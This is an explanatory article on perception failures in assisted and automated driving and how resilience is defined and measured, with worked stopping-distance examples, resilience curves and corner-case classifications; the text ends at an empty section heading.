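# Resilience of AI perception in assisted and automated driving: what it means in anomalous situations and how it is assessed

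## How do these cars perceive the road, and who acts when perception fails?

A car that steers and brakes itself has to work out from sensor data where the road runs, what is on it and what is moving. Engineers call this part of the system perception, and they now build most of it from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In assisted driving, the car controls steering and speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human watching the road. The sensors and software can be much alike in both, but the two differ in who has to act when perception fails. Perception fails most readily in situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

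### A stopped truck in low sun

A car might be following a van at 100 km/h on a motorway, with the late-afternoon sun just above the road ahead. The van then changes lanes, revealing a stationary truck. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a 2018 crash into a parked fire truck that began with the same kind of lane change.

The car has little room to stop. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers assisted driving, treats a collision as imminent once braking gentler than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), stopping at 5 m/s² takes v²/2a = 27.8²/10, or about 77 metres. At 130 km/h it takes about 130 metres. The car travels another 14 metres at the lower speed for each half-second the system takes to produce its output, so with a half-second delay it needs to recognise the truck from about 90 metres away.

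The camera supplies the most detail. Light passes through a lens and a colour filter onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the raw signal into a picture. A single picture contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. A low sun saturates the sensor's pixels around it, reduces contrast, and turns the shadowed back of the truck into a dark patch beside a very bright one. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare and low sun angles among the conditions that degrade cameras severely, though often only briefly. Better hardware reduces the problem, and the robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports that its newest cameras pick out detail in deep shadow even under the direct glare of high beams.

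Lidar supplies its own light by firing laser pulses, and it measures distance by timing their echoes. A pulse that hits the truck at 100 metres returns after about 0.67 microseconds (2 × 100 m divided by the speed of light). Thousands of these echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Low sun has little effect on lidar, but fog, rain and snow affect it considerably because droplets and flakes scatter the pulses, as does dirt on the sensor's window. Very dark surfaces can absorb a pulse completely. On a dry afternoon, lidar is probably the most likely of the three sensors to detect the truck.

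Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures the range and direction of whatever reflects them. It also uses the Doppler shift to measure speed along the line of sight. Glare and fog have little effect on it, but it has difficulty with the truck because the truck is stationary. According to *RaMOD* (2026), a stationary object at an angle θ from the car's direction of travel has a measured speed of −v cos θ, where v is the car's own speed. The truck dead ahead therefore shows up at −27.8 m/s, and a signpost five degrees to the side at −27.7 m/s. That difference of 0.1 m/s is smaller than the roughly 0.25 m/s that most automotive radars can resolve, according to *SAFERad* (2025). The truck therefore has the same Doppler signature as the roadside, whereas the van had stood out at around zero because it was moving at nearly the car's own speed.

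Older radars also don't measure height, so a sign above the lane and a truck stopped in it can look alike. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, the radars then common in cars with automatic braking could not distinguish very well between a road sign and a stopped vehicle, and a car that braked for everything ahead would produce endless false alarms. Newer "4D" radars help by measuring elevation too, and Waymo (2020) introduced an imaging radar partly to track objects that are stopped or barely moving. The returns are still noisy, with strong clutter from road surfaces and guardrails, and ghost reflections, where a signal bounces off several surfaces and makes an object appear where there is none (*Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection*, 2026).

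### From detections to the brake

A neural network takes in the images, and in many designs the lidar and radar points too, and outputs a list of detections. Each detection has a class (such as "truck"), a position, a size, and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how strongly the input matches what the network learned to label as that class. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that 90% of such detections are correct, and a wrong detection can have a high score.

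The system then discards any object that scores below a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the truck in the glare scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.5. The system discards the truck, which is a false negative, a real object that perception fails to report. If the developers lower the threshold to 0.3, the truck stays, but so does the shadow of a bridge that scored 0.32, and the car brakes for it. That is a false positive, a reported object that does not exist. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other; reducing both takes a better detector or more information. The same tradeoff appears at a lower level, in the raw radar data, where *SAFERad* examines the rates of both errors at different settings of a filter that removes weak reflections.

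Both errors occur in customers' cars. In *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a section of its owner's manual, Tesla warns that its cruise control may not brake for a stationary vehicle revealed when the one ahead moves out of the way, particularly above 80 km/h. It also warns that the car may slow for objects that do not exist. Braking hard for such an object endangers the people in the vehicle behind. Carrier Management reported that more than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained of unintended emergency braking, and that ten of them said the road had been clear.

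After detection, the software links objects from one frame to the next, combines the evidence from different sensors, predicts where everything will go and plans a path and a speed. The planner uses the list of detected objects to decide whether to brake. If the truck is missing from that list, the planner treats the lane as empty, and the correct response to an empty lane is to speed up. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a page from an older owner's manual, describes a system that behaves this way. Above about 30 km/h, when the target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one, the system ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed, so the driver has to brake.

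### Modular and end-to-end systems

The chain above is a modular system, in which separate components for perception, prediction and planning pass on results such as boxes and trajectories. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the main advantages are that engineers can debug such a system more easily and replace one part without changing the rest. After a near miss, for example, they can open the log and look for the truck in the object list. The main drawback is that errors pass from one component to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Each handover also loses information. A dark patch with a confidence of 0.35 might have been reason enough to lift off the accelerator, but the planner never receives it if the threshold has removed it.

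End-to-end systems address that loss. One network maps sensor data to a driving plan, and developers train it as a whole. They compare its plan with a good one (often what a human driver did) and adjust every layer to reduce the difference. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, says in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that these corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs, so perception learns whatever is useful for driving.

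The term "end-to-end" covers more than it used to. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the narrow meaning for early networks that turned camera images directly into steering. Many current designs keep recognisable stages for detection, mapping and prediction inside the network, but train them to serve the final plan. An end-to-end system may therefore still produce a list of detected objects, but it need not, and without one an engineer cannot simply check whether the system detected the truck.

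The usual objection to pure end-to-end systems is that they are hard to interpret. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that they risk failures nobody can explain. Waymo has itself moved towards fewer, larger models, and it adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This is sensible, but the layer can reject a path into a truck only if the truck appears in the data it receives.

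### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla's driving features rely on cameras, which are cheap. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates the cost of cameras as low, radar as medium and lidar as high. Cameras are also the only one of these three sensors that can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and training on a single type of data is simpler. However, glare from the sun can impair all the forward-facing cameras at once.

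Waymo instead combines several types of sensor. Its current design has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views out to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). The company holds that its driverless mileage proves cameras alone are not enough. The mileage shows that a multi-sensor car can run a driverless service, but it does not show that a camera-only car could not, because Waymo did not run one for comparison. The physical argument is stronger, since low sun blinds a camera but barely affects lidar and radar, so the three do not all fail together in those conditions.

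*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both camera and lidar as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and only radar as very good. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar alone gives only coarse geometry. In a snowstorm, a car with all three sensor types may therefore have only radar working well, and radar is the least able of the three to tell what an object is.

Using more sensors also introduces conflicts between their outputs. If lidar returns a solid cluster of points where the camera network detects nothing, the system needs a written or learned rule to decide which output to use. Possenti and colleagues add that methods that combine sensors can hide the degradation of one of them without identifying which is at fault. Adding a sensor also doesn't remove the need for a human. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, written for a system with both camera and radar, still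 lists sun glare as a condition for abnormal operation and stopped vehicles among the things the sensor cannot detect.

### Who is the fallback

The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard vocabulary for dividing the work between human and machine. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation by the role each party is meant to play, not by how well the system performs.

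| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who acts when perception fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver |
| 1–2 (assisted driving) | The driver, supervising the system | The driver, at once |
| 3 (ADS) | The system | A human who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4–5 (ADS) | The system | The system itself |

Automatic emergency braking does not count towards a car's automation level, because it acts only for a moment. A car at any level may have it.

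In assisted driving, the driver has to act when the car fails to perceive a hazard. UNECE states in its regulation that these systems are not designed to handle every situation and that the driver remains responsible throughout. Under SAE International's definitions, a temporary lapse at Level 1 or 2 that stems from a design limitation is not a "system failure". A cruise control that misses a stopped truck in glare may therefore be working as designed. It need not warn the driver, who has to spot the truck through the same glare. The driver's attention is the weak point, and after two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, the NTSB found that the car's driver monitoring was ineffective at detecting distraction.

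At Level 3, the human may look away but must respond when the system requests it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. This works for a fault that the system can detect, such as a failed radar, but not for a truck that perception has missed, because the miss triggers no request.

At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has a duty to step in. The ADS must bring the vehicle by itself to what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition" and newer UN rules call a "mitigated risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A remote assistant may give advice, but the ADS still does the driving. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This helps when the car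 has already stopped because the ADS is uncertain, but not when the ADS wrongly treats the road as clear and keeps driving towards a truck.

### The design domain and the training data

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including road types, places, speeds, weather and time of day. Only Level 5 systems have an unlimited ODD. For lower levels, one of SAE International's examples is a feature restricted to low-speed traffic on motorways in fair weather with good lane markings.

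An ODD excludes only conditions that its designers thought of and could name, such as snow, so strange situations can still arise inside it. Our truck is standing on a dry motorway in daylight, which is within many plausible ODDs. A car can also leave its ODD during a drive, as rain sets in or lane lines fade. SAE International leaves it to the ADS to determine when such a change calls for the fallback, so the car's own sensors have to detect that it has left the ODD.

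Inside the ODD, what the network can recognise depends on its training data, which mostly follow the frequencies of ordinary driving. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that one motorway frame in 100,000 shows a truck stopped in the car's own lane and one in 50 has low sun ahead. If the two are independent, one frame in five million shows both. A training set of 100 million frames would then hold tens of millions of frames of moving traffic in good light, but only about 20 of a stopped truck with low sun ahead. Since frames come in sequences, all 20 could well show the same truck.

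Training makes this worse because developers adjust a network to reduce its average error, in which each situation counts in proportion to its share of the data. At a share of one in five million, the truck barely affects the average even if the network fails on it completely. Developers can collect more rare cases, give them extra weight or simulate them, but they have to know which cases to look for. Possenti and colleagues find that public datasets of adverse conditions concentrate on weather and largely leave out faults inside the sensors, such as drifting calibration or failing electronics.

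Networks that learn to drive by imitating humans see few examples of recovering from a bad position, because good drivers seldom get into one. According to Guan and colleagues, a small deviation therefore puts the car into a state that is rare in the training data, the network's next output is worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

Each of these situations is rare, but there are many of them and fleets drive long distances. Waymo writes that it regularly encounters one-in-a-million events because its cars cover millions of miles a week. A fleet driving two million miles a week will encounter something that happens once in a million miles about a hundred times a year.

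## What does resilience mean for a driving system?

Resilience usually means how well a car copes with a situation that its perception handles badly. Engineers define it in several incompatible ways, so the same car can be resilient under one definition and not under another. Suppose a robotaxi enters thick fog, pulls onto the hard shoulder and stays there for an hour after the fog has cleared. Nobody is hurt, but the passenger misses a flight. The car is resilient if the definition only requires it to avoid harm, but not if it must also resume the trip soon after conditions improve.

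### Competing definitions

In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie defines resilience as the "persistence of dependability when facing changes". These changes may be functional, environmental or technological, including unforeseen ones. A dependable system delivers service that people can justifiably trust, without unacceptably frequent or severe failures. Three of the six main attributes of dependability matter most for the robotaxi: safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), reliability (continuity of service) and availability (readiness for use).

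In *Resilience*, Laprie (2007) points out that this definition does not exclude failure. The robotaxi may abandon some trips and still be resilient, provided this doesn't happen too often or end too badly, though how often is too often remains open. Laprie also observes that the attributes tend to conflict. The robotaxi's hour on the shoulder preserves safety but reduces availability, and the definition contains no rule for trading one against the other.

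Resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, puts more weight on continuing to operate. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel traces how the school's definition widened. In 2006, a resilient system had to be able to maintain or regain a stable state after a mishap. By 2010, it had to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so as to "sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions". Hollnagel now includes responding to opportunities as well as disturbances, and insists that resilience concerns how systems perform, not only how they stay safe. On this view, the idle hour counts against the operator, which succeeds if passengers still get across town in the foggy season, perhaps because it read the forecast and sent its cars by slower roads.

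In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) describes resilience as the opposite of brittleness, which is a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its limits. A detector that works perfectly up to a certain density of fog and then misses everything is brittle, even if that density is high. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) also holds that coping with surprises is fundamentally a human capability. The evidence from emergency medicine, space mission control and web operations shows how much people contribute in those fields, but not that automation will never be able to cope with surprises.

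If Woods is right, though, resilience belongs to the operator's whole organisation, including its remote assistants and engineers, rather than to the car. In assisted driving too, resilience depends on what counts as the system. A steering feature that switches off in fog has lost all of its function, but the car and an attentive driver together may have lost very little.

*Understanding resilience* (2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, defines resilience for machines as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". Its example is an ant colony in a new habitat, which changes its behaviour to survive instead of repeating what worked before. Mathematically, this is a constrained optimisation, in which the car should choose the most useful behaviour among those whose risk stays below a limit. Stopping on the shoulder keeps the risk below that limit,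 but it is the right choice only if driving on slowly would not.

A safety monitor that reserves room for comfortable braking intervenes early and often. In *Resilience Revisited*, the institute's director, Mario Trapp (2025), proposes that the monitor enforce only what is physically necessary and that a separate component handle comfort, trying to drive so that the monitor rarely has to act. In his example, the braking distance shrinks from 24.1 metres to 9.6. These figures match stops from 50 km/h at about 4 m/s², which is fairly comfortable, and about 10 m/s², which is close to the limit of good tyres on dry tarmac. The gain depends on conditions, since no car brakes at 10 m/s² on a wet road, and roads in fog are often wet.

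Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025), in *Resilience-By-Design*, worked from existing standards. They searched the online database of ISO, the international standards body, found 70 entries for "resilience" and selected nine definitions as relevant. Three elements recurred: resistance to disruption, controlled degradation and recovery. Their own definition is the ability to "maintain its intended functionality and availability despite unexpected disruptive events". They derive four properties from it and from the resilience curve described below:

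- Disruption tolerance is the ability to cope with events beyond the specific faults that engineers identified in advance.
- Detection is the ability to notice a disruption early.
- Adaptability is the ability to respond with suitable measures, including a planned reduction in function.
- Recoverability, which they consider the most important, is the ability to return to normal quickly.

They also found that resilience, unlike safety and cybersecurity, has no automotive standard of its own. Their proposal is still conceptual, and they leave a case study to later work. The one-sentence definition is weaker than the four properties. Taken literally, it excludes any car that pulls over, because the car has not maintained its function. It also doesn't mention safety, so a car that drove through the fog with impaired perception and avoided a collision by luck would count as resilient. A better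 definition for a car is the ability to keep functioning acceptably through an unexpected disruption, or to reduce function safely and then recover it.

Research on driving software often defines resilience more narrowly. *Argus* (2025), a paper on end-to-end driving systems, defines it as continuously monitoring for hazards and acting to mitigate them. This definition covers detection and adaptation more fully than the car's return to normal operation.

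### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots a system's capability over time, before, during and after a disruption. The idea took hold in earthquake research, where a 2003 study plotted the service delivered by a community's infrastructure and measured the loss of resilience as the area between full service and the curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes this early curve as a triangle, with a sudden drop and a steady recovery. A later version, the trapezoid, adds a gradual decline and a period at the lowest level of capability.

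Mpidi Bita and colleagues divide the curve into four phases. The detection phase starts when a disruption occurs while the system is at its normal capability, and lasts until the system detects it. In the degradation phase, capability falls, but less in a robust system than in a fragile one. In the mitigation phase, the system acts to halt the decline. In the recovery phase, capability rises again and may end below, at or above its original level. It can end above that level if, for example, the system has learned from the event.

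This order fits a cyber-attack better than fog. Fog shortens a camera's view whether or not the software detects it, so perception often degrades before the system detects the problem, if it ever does. It also helps to separate the involuntary decline in perception from the deliberate reduction in speed that should follow, because a single curve can mix them up.

Suppose that a car can reliably detect a stopped vehicle at 200 metres in clear air, and call that 100% capability. It enters a fog bank. Capability falls in a straight line to 40%, or 80 metres, within 4 seconds, stays there for 20 seconds and then recovers in a straight line over 10 seconds. The loss is the area between full capability and the curve, L = ∫(1 − C(t)) dt, where C(t) is capability as a fraction of normal:

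| Part of the curve | Duration | Calculation | Loss (capability-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 4 s | ½ × 4 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| At the bottom | 20 s | 20 × 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Recovering | 10 s | ½ × 10 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Whole event | 34 s | | 16.2 |

At normal capability, the car would have accumulated 34 capability-seconds in 34 seconds. It accumulated 17.8, so its mean capability was about 52% of normal.

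Whether the car was safe depends on its speed, which the curve does not show. As in the example of the truck in low sun, a car at 100 km/h needs about 91 metres to stop. If it holds that speed, it cannot stop within the distance it can see for about 21 of the 34 seconds. If it starts to slow gently, at 2 m/s², within three seconds of entering the fog, it can always stop in time. A car at 80 km/h needs only about 61 metres, well within the 80 metres it can see. A truck standing in the fog would therefore endanger only the car that holds 100 km/h, although the curve, the loss of 16.2 and the mean of 52% are the same at both speeds.

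Very different curves can also have the same score. A car whose perception fails completely for 16.2 seconds and then returns at once has lost 16.2 capability-seconds too, and at 100 km/h it has travelled 450 metres without perception. *Resilient-By-Design* (2024), a paper on wireless networks, likewise objects that area measures can give identical scores to two systems that recover in different ways.

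The mean also depends on when the analyst starts and stops measuring. The same fog bank gives a mean of 73% over a full minute that includes 26 seconds of clear driving. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained machine-learning models to find the boundaries between phases, because boundaries drawn by hand make the results depend on the analyst. In simulated wireless networks, their best models estimated the overall measures with average errors below 1%. On a simulated airport, which was not in the training data, the errors ranged from 1.65% to 9.56%. They did not test the method on driving. It would make scores more consistent, but the mean would still contain no information about speed.

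One remedy is to compare capability with what the situation demands. *System Resilience*, a chapter by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online handbook for systems engineers, defines resilience as providing "required capability when facing adversity". One of its candidate measures is the ratio of capability provided to the minimum needed, integrated over time. For the car that stays at 100 km/h, that ratio falls to 80/91, or 0.88, which correctly indicates danger. But its average over the 34 seconds is 1.15, because the long view at either end of the fog bank offsets the short view inside it. Seeing farther than necessary before the fog doesn't help a car stop within it, so the lowest ratio should be reported.

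Vogel and Langendörfer (2026), in *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, plot risk over time instead of performance. In their model, a disruption raises risk to a peak r₀, after which it decays as r₀e^(−λt), where λ sets the speed of recovery. The total exposure is then r₀/λ. A peak of 0.8 that decays at 0.4 per second and a peak of 0.2 that decays at 0.1 per second both give a total of 2, so the model treats the peak and the rate of decay as separate quantities. Risk is closer to what matters on a road than capability is, but they demonstrate the model only on a simplified energy store, and its smooth decay assumes that the system survives the peak, so it does not describe a car that hits a truck and has no recovery phase.

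### How resilience differs from its neighbours

The same fog bank helps to separate resilience from several terms that people often use in its place.

*Robustness* describes how much capability a system loses in difficult conditions. A car whose view shrinks from 200 metres to 150 is more robust to this fog than one whose view shrinks to 80. Fraunhofer IKS cites a standard definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. It argues that resilience begins where making the system sturdier is no longer enough and the system has to behave differently. A robust car may never need to slow down, but if the fog is too thick for it, robustness alone won't make it do so.

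*Reliability* is the ability to perform as required for a given time under given conditions. If those conditions exclude fog, a car can have an excellent reliability record and still be unable to handle a fog bank. In an interview with the magazine Increment, David D. Woods calls reliability "a record from the past", which predicts well only if the future resembles it. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) notes that highly reliable systems may lack the capacity to adapt.

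*Functional safety*, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, deals with failures in electrical and electronic components. The standard covers a breakdown of the heater that keeps the camera window clear, but not fog, although a misted window and fog may produce much the same grey picture.

*Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)*, the subject of ISO 21448, covers cases like the fog, where every component works as designed but the car still fails to detect the truck because the design has limits. Mpidi Bita and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that failed to recognise a trailer crossing its path because the radar did not detect the trailer and the camera did not identify its white side as an obstacle. Engineers working on SOTIF look for such triggering conditions in advance, then improve the design or restrict where the system may operate.

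*Cybersecurity*, covered by ISO/SAE 21434, concerns problems that somebody deliberately causes or exploits. An attacker might forge a message that the road ahead is clear, so that the car enters fog too fast. The standard focuses on the vehicle and its internal components, and covers outside systems, such as the servers that send such messages, less fully.

Whatever the cause, resilience covers detecting the problem, slowing down, holding a safe state and returning to normal. The misted window, the fog bank and the forged message could all produce a similar curve. But recovery depends on the cause, because fog lifts by itself, a mechanic has to repair a faulty heater, and a forged message remains dangerous until the car stops accepting messages from its source.

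One can fairly object that much of this is old work under a new name. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already address fallback and the manoeuvre that stops the car. Resilience therefore adds less than some of its advocates suggest. It adds combinations of causes that neither standard covers, disruptions that no analysis listed and, most importantly, the period after the car has stopped.

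### Has a car that blocks the road been resilient?

Suppose the robotaxi stops in a traffic lane instead of on the shoulder. It has avoided a collision, but nobody can get past it.

The argument for putting safety first is that a death, unlike a delay, cannot be undone. If a measure of resilience combined completed trips and avoided crashes into one score, enough completed trips could make up for a crash. It would also reward operators for driving on when perception is in doubt, which is when they are most tempted to, because each stop costs money and draws complaints. The Fraunhofer definition prevents this by considering utility only among options that are already safe, so a car that can barely make out a truck ahead is right to stop, even if the truck turns out to be a shadow.

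Those who want to count availability reply that a car in a garage is safe, but nobody would call it resilient. They also dispute that a stopped car is safe. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated cars that stopped and caused trouble. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. Woods calls this pattern in organisations "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive", meaning that each part does what is sensible for itself but makes matters worse for the rest.

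Reports of this kind show that stopping can do harm, but they can't show that it does more harm than driving on, because stops that prevent crashes rarely make the news. Tandon and colleagues do not estimate how many such stops there were.

Much of the disagreement comes from whose safety people have in mind. A car that holds up an ambulance endangers the patient, so it fails on safety, regardless of availability. The same is true of a car that stops just beyond a bend, where the next driver may run into it. Engineering terminology allows for such remaining risk, since the mitigated, or minimal, risk condition is only the least risky state the car can reach. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports a distinction by Stolte and colleagues, under which such a condition may still carry more risk than a "safe state" permits.

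The remaining case is a stop that endangers nobody but inconveniences many, like the hour on the shoulder. The car seems to have been safe but only partly resilient, because it detected the fog and reduced its function safely but did not recover. A car must be safe first, and availability measures how well it performs within that limit. If availability were irrelevant, the recovery part of the curve would be meaningless.

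Recovery is also the stage with the least detailed rules. Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for a car to make such a stop, including local fog banks, and found that regulations and standards leave the return to traffic largely unspecified. Under EU rules, the car may leave only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The operator may be overseeing several cars and may have poor data from the stopped one. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier research in which the acceptability of these stops depends on how often they happen, how dangerous the car's position is and how quickly somebody resolves them.

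The average number of robotaxis stranded at any moment is proportional to both how often they stop and how long they wait for help. If each of 1,000 robotaxis stops once a week and waits half an hour, the average is about three (1,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 168 hours in a week). Cutting the wait to ten minutes lowers it to about one. The number can be much higher at times, because a fog bank or a network fault can stop many cars at once. In San Francisco in 2023, according to a court case in Tandon and colleagues' collection, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road.

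## Which situations count as anomalous?

A situation is anomalous if it differs from what developers trained a driving system on or from what they designed it to handle. It can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. For example, a network may have learned from thousands of pictures of flooded roads even though the car cannot safely drive through one. A child in a dinosaur costume may not appear in the training data, but designers would still expect the car to stop.

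Researchers more often write about "edge cases" and "corner cases". In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no consistent definition of an edge case. Under one proposal in their review, an edge case is an extreme value of a single parameter, such as record rainfall, and a corner case is an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as moderate rain, dusk and a pedestrian in a dark coat. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

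The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines edge cases as whatever the training data lack or under-represent, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman goes too far when he adds that a car without an equipment defect has by definition met an edge case whenever it makes a mistake. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, are inherently hard for a single type of sensor, and more training pictures may not help with those. And if every mistake is an edge case, the term doesn't help explain why the car made the mistake.

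### Corner-case levels

The usual classification in perception research has five levels. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) orders them by how hard they should be to detect, easiest first, and gives several road examples of each. The last column of the table below adds what a test would have to examine.

| Level | Road example | What a test has to examine |
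|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The car turns west at sunset and the sun overexposes the picture | Brightness values |
| Domain | Snow lies piled along the city's streets after days of heavy snowfall | The look of the whole picture |
| Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Regions that match no known class |
| Scene | A tree lies on the street after a storm | Where known objects are, and how many |
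| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | A sequence of pictures |

This version covers cameras only. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) extends the levels to lidar and radar, and adds a hardware level for defects such as a broken lens. Dirt on the lens stays one level higher. The distinction is practical because a wiper can remove dirt without the workshop visit that a broken lens requires.

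Real situations often belong to several levels at once. The stopped truck in low sun combines overexposure (pixel level) with a known object in an unusual place (scene level). A test that checks only brightness would raise an alarm every sunny evening, whether or not a truck was there.

The scenario level also mixes unfamiliarity with danger. Breitenstein and colleagues include "risky" scenarios that appear in the training data, such as overtaking a cyclist, and "novel" ones that add no danger, such as a first encounter with a railway crossing whose gates are open. Of these two examples, a detector of unfamiliar scenes should flag only the crossing, and a detector of danger should flag only the overtaking.

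### Covariate and semantic shift

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that lists of examples do not account for what a particular network has learned. They propose defining corner cases relative to the training data instead. Let x be what the sensor records, y the correct label, and P the distribution of such pairs in the training data. A new pair is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain practically nothing like it.

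A situation can be anomalous in two main ways. In a covariate shift, familiar things appear under unfamiliar conditions, so P(x) ≈ 0 for the image x but P(y) > 0 for the object class y. In a semantic shift, something unfamiliar appears under familiar conditions, so P(y) ≈ 0 although the image as a whole still looks ordinary. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street images, includes neither bad weather nor aeroplanes. For a network trained only on Cityscapes, a pedestrian in heavy snow is a covariate shift and an aeroplane on the road is a semantic shift.

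Covariate shifts usually affect the whole picture and semantic shifts only part of it, so they call for different detectors. Schmidt and colleagues used two networks that can pick out unknown objects, such as a bear, by marking the pixels they are uncertain about. When the researchers averaged that uncertainty over the whole picture to detect unfamiliar weather or places, the results were worse than chance in most comparisons.

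The older levels fit this scheme only partly. Pixel and domain cases are covariate shifts, and object cases are semantic. A fallen tree may not be an anomaly for a network that recognises trees wherever they are. A child hidden behind a parked car fits neither type, because nothing in the picture is unusual until the child appears. The car has to slow down beforehand, based on prior knowledge that children sometimes run out from behind parked cars.

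Some cases meet the general definition of a corner case without being either a covariate or a semantic shift. Koopman asks what a car would do about a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. That patch of the picture looks like many others in the training data, so P(x) > 0. The correct label, "person", is also common, so P(y) > 0. But such a patch almost never has that label in the data, so P(x, y) ≈ 0. A detector for unfamiliar pictures or objects may therefore miss it.

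The condition "≈ 0" is also difficult to apply literally, because no camera records exactly the same picture twice, so every new picture has a probability close to zero. A usable test therefore needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, both of which its designers must choose. Fog, for example, becomes anomalous gradually. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, light fog was hard to distinguish from clear weather, while the densest fog was easy to distinguish. The better of their two networks scored 75.8 on a standard measure of labelling accuracy in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the densest. The loss of accuracy roughly matched the degree of unfamiliarity, which is useful for a detector, but three densities of simulated fog are not enough to show that this relationship holds in general.

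### Known, unknown and hazardous scenarios

Safety engineers use ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to sort scenarios into four areas according to whether developers know about the scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it. Developers can address known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for unknown hazardous ones and can only estimate the remaining risk from those they have not found.

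"Known" here means known to the developers, regardless of what the network was trained on. Engineers can know that roads flood even if their network has never trained on a flood. A network can also have trained on a strange scene that no engineer has noticed among millions of pictures. An anomaly detector in the car therefore cannot determine whether a scenario is unknown in the SOTIF sense.

A scenario becomes hazardous through a triggering condition, which ISO (2022) defines as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to prevent or catch foreseeable misuse. In its example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. The weakness it exposes, such as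 inaccurate classification, is called a functional insufficiency. Harm occurs only if the braking is also dangerous in that scenario, for example because a lorry is close behind, and nobody gets the situation under control in time.

Functional insufficiencies come in two forms. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range, which better hardware may fix. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. For example, if the requirements omit an uncommon road sign, the system cannot process it, even with a better camera.

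In assisted driving, harm may require two triggering conditions at once. ISO describes a Level 2 highway system with a camera that watches the driver. One condition makes the car steer along a wrong path, and another stops the camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. If each occurs in one hour out of 1,000 and they are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a million. But they would coincide far more often if a single cause produced both. Low sun, for example, may hide the lane markings, and it also makes drivers put on sunglasses, which could hide their eyes from the camera.

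### One scenario from unknown to known

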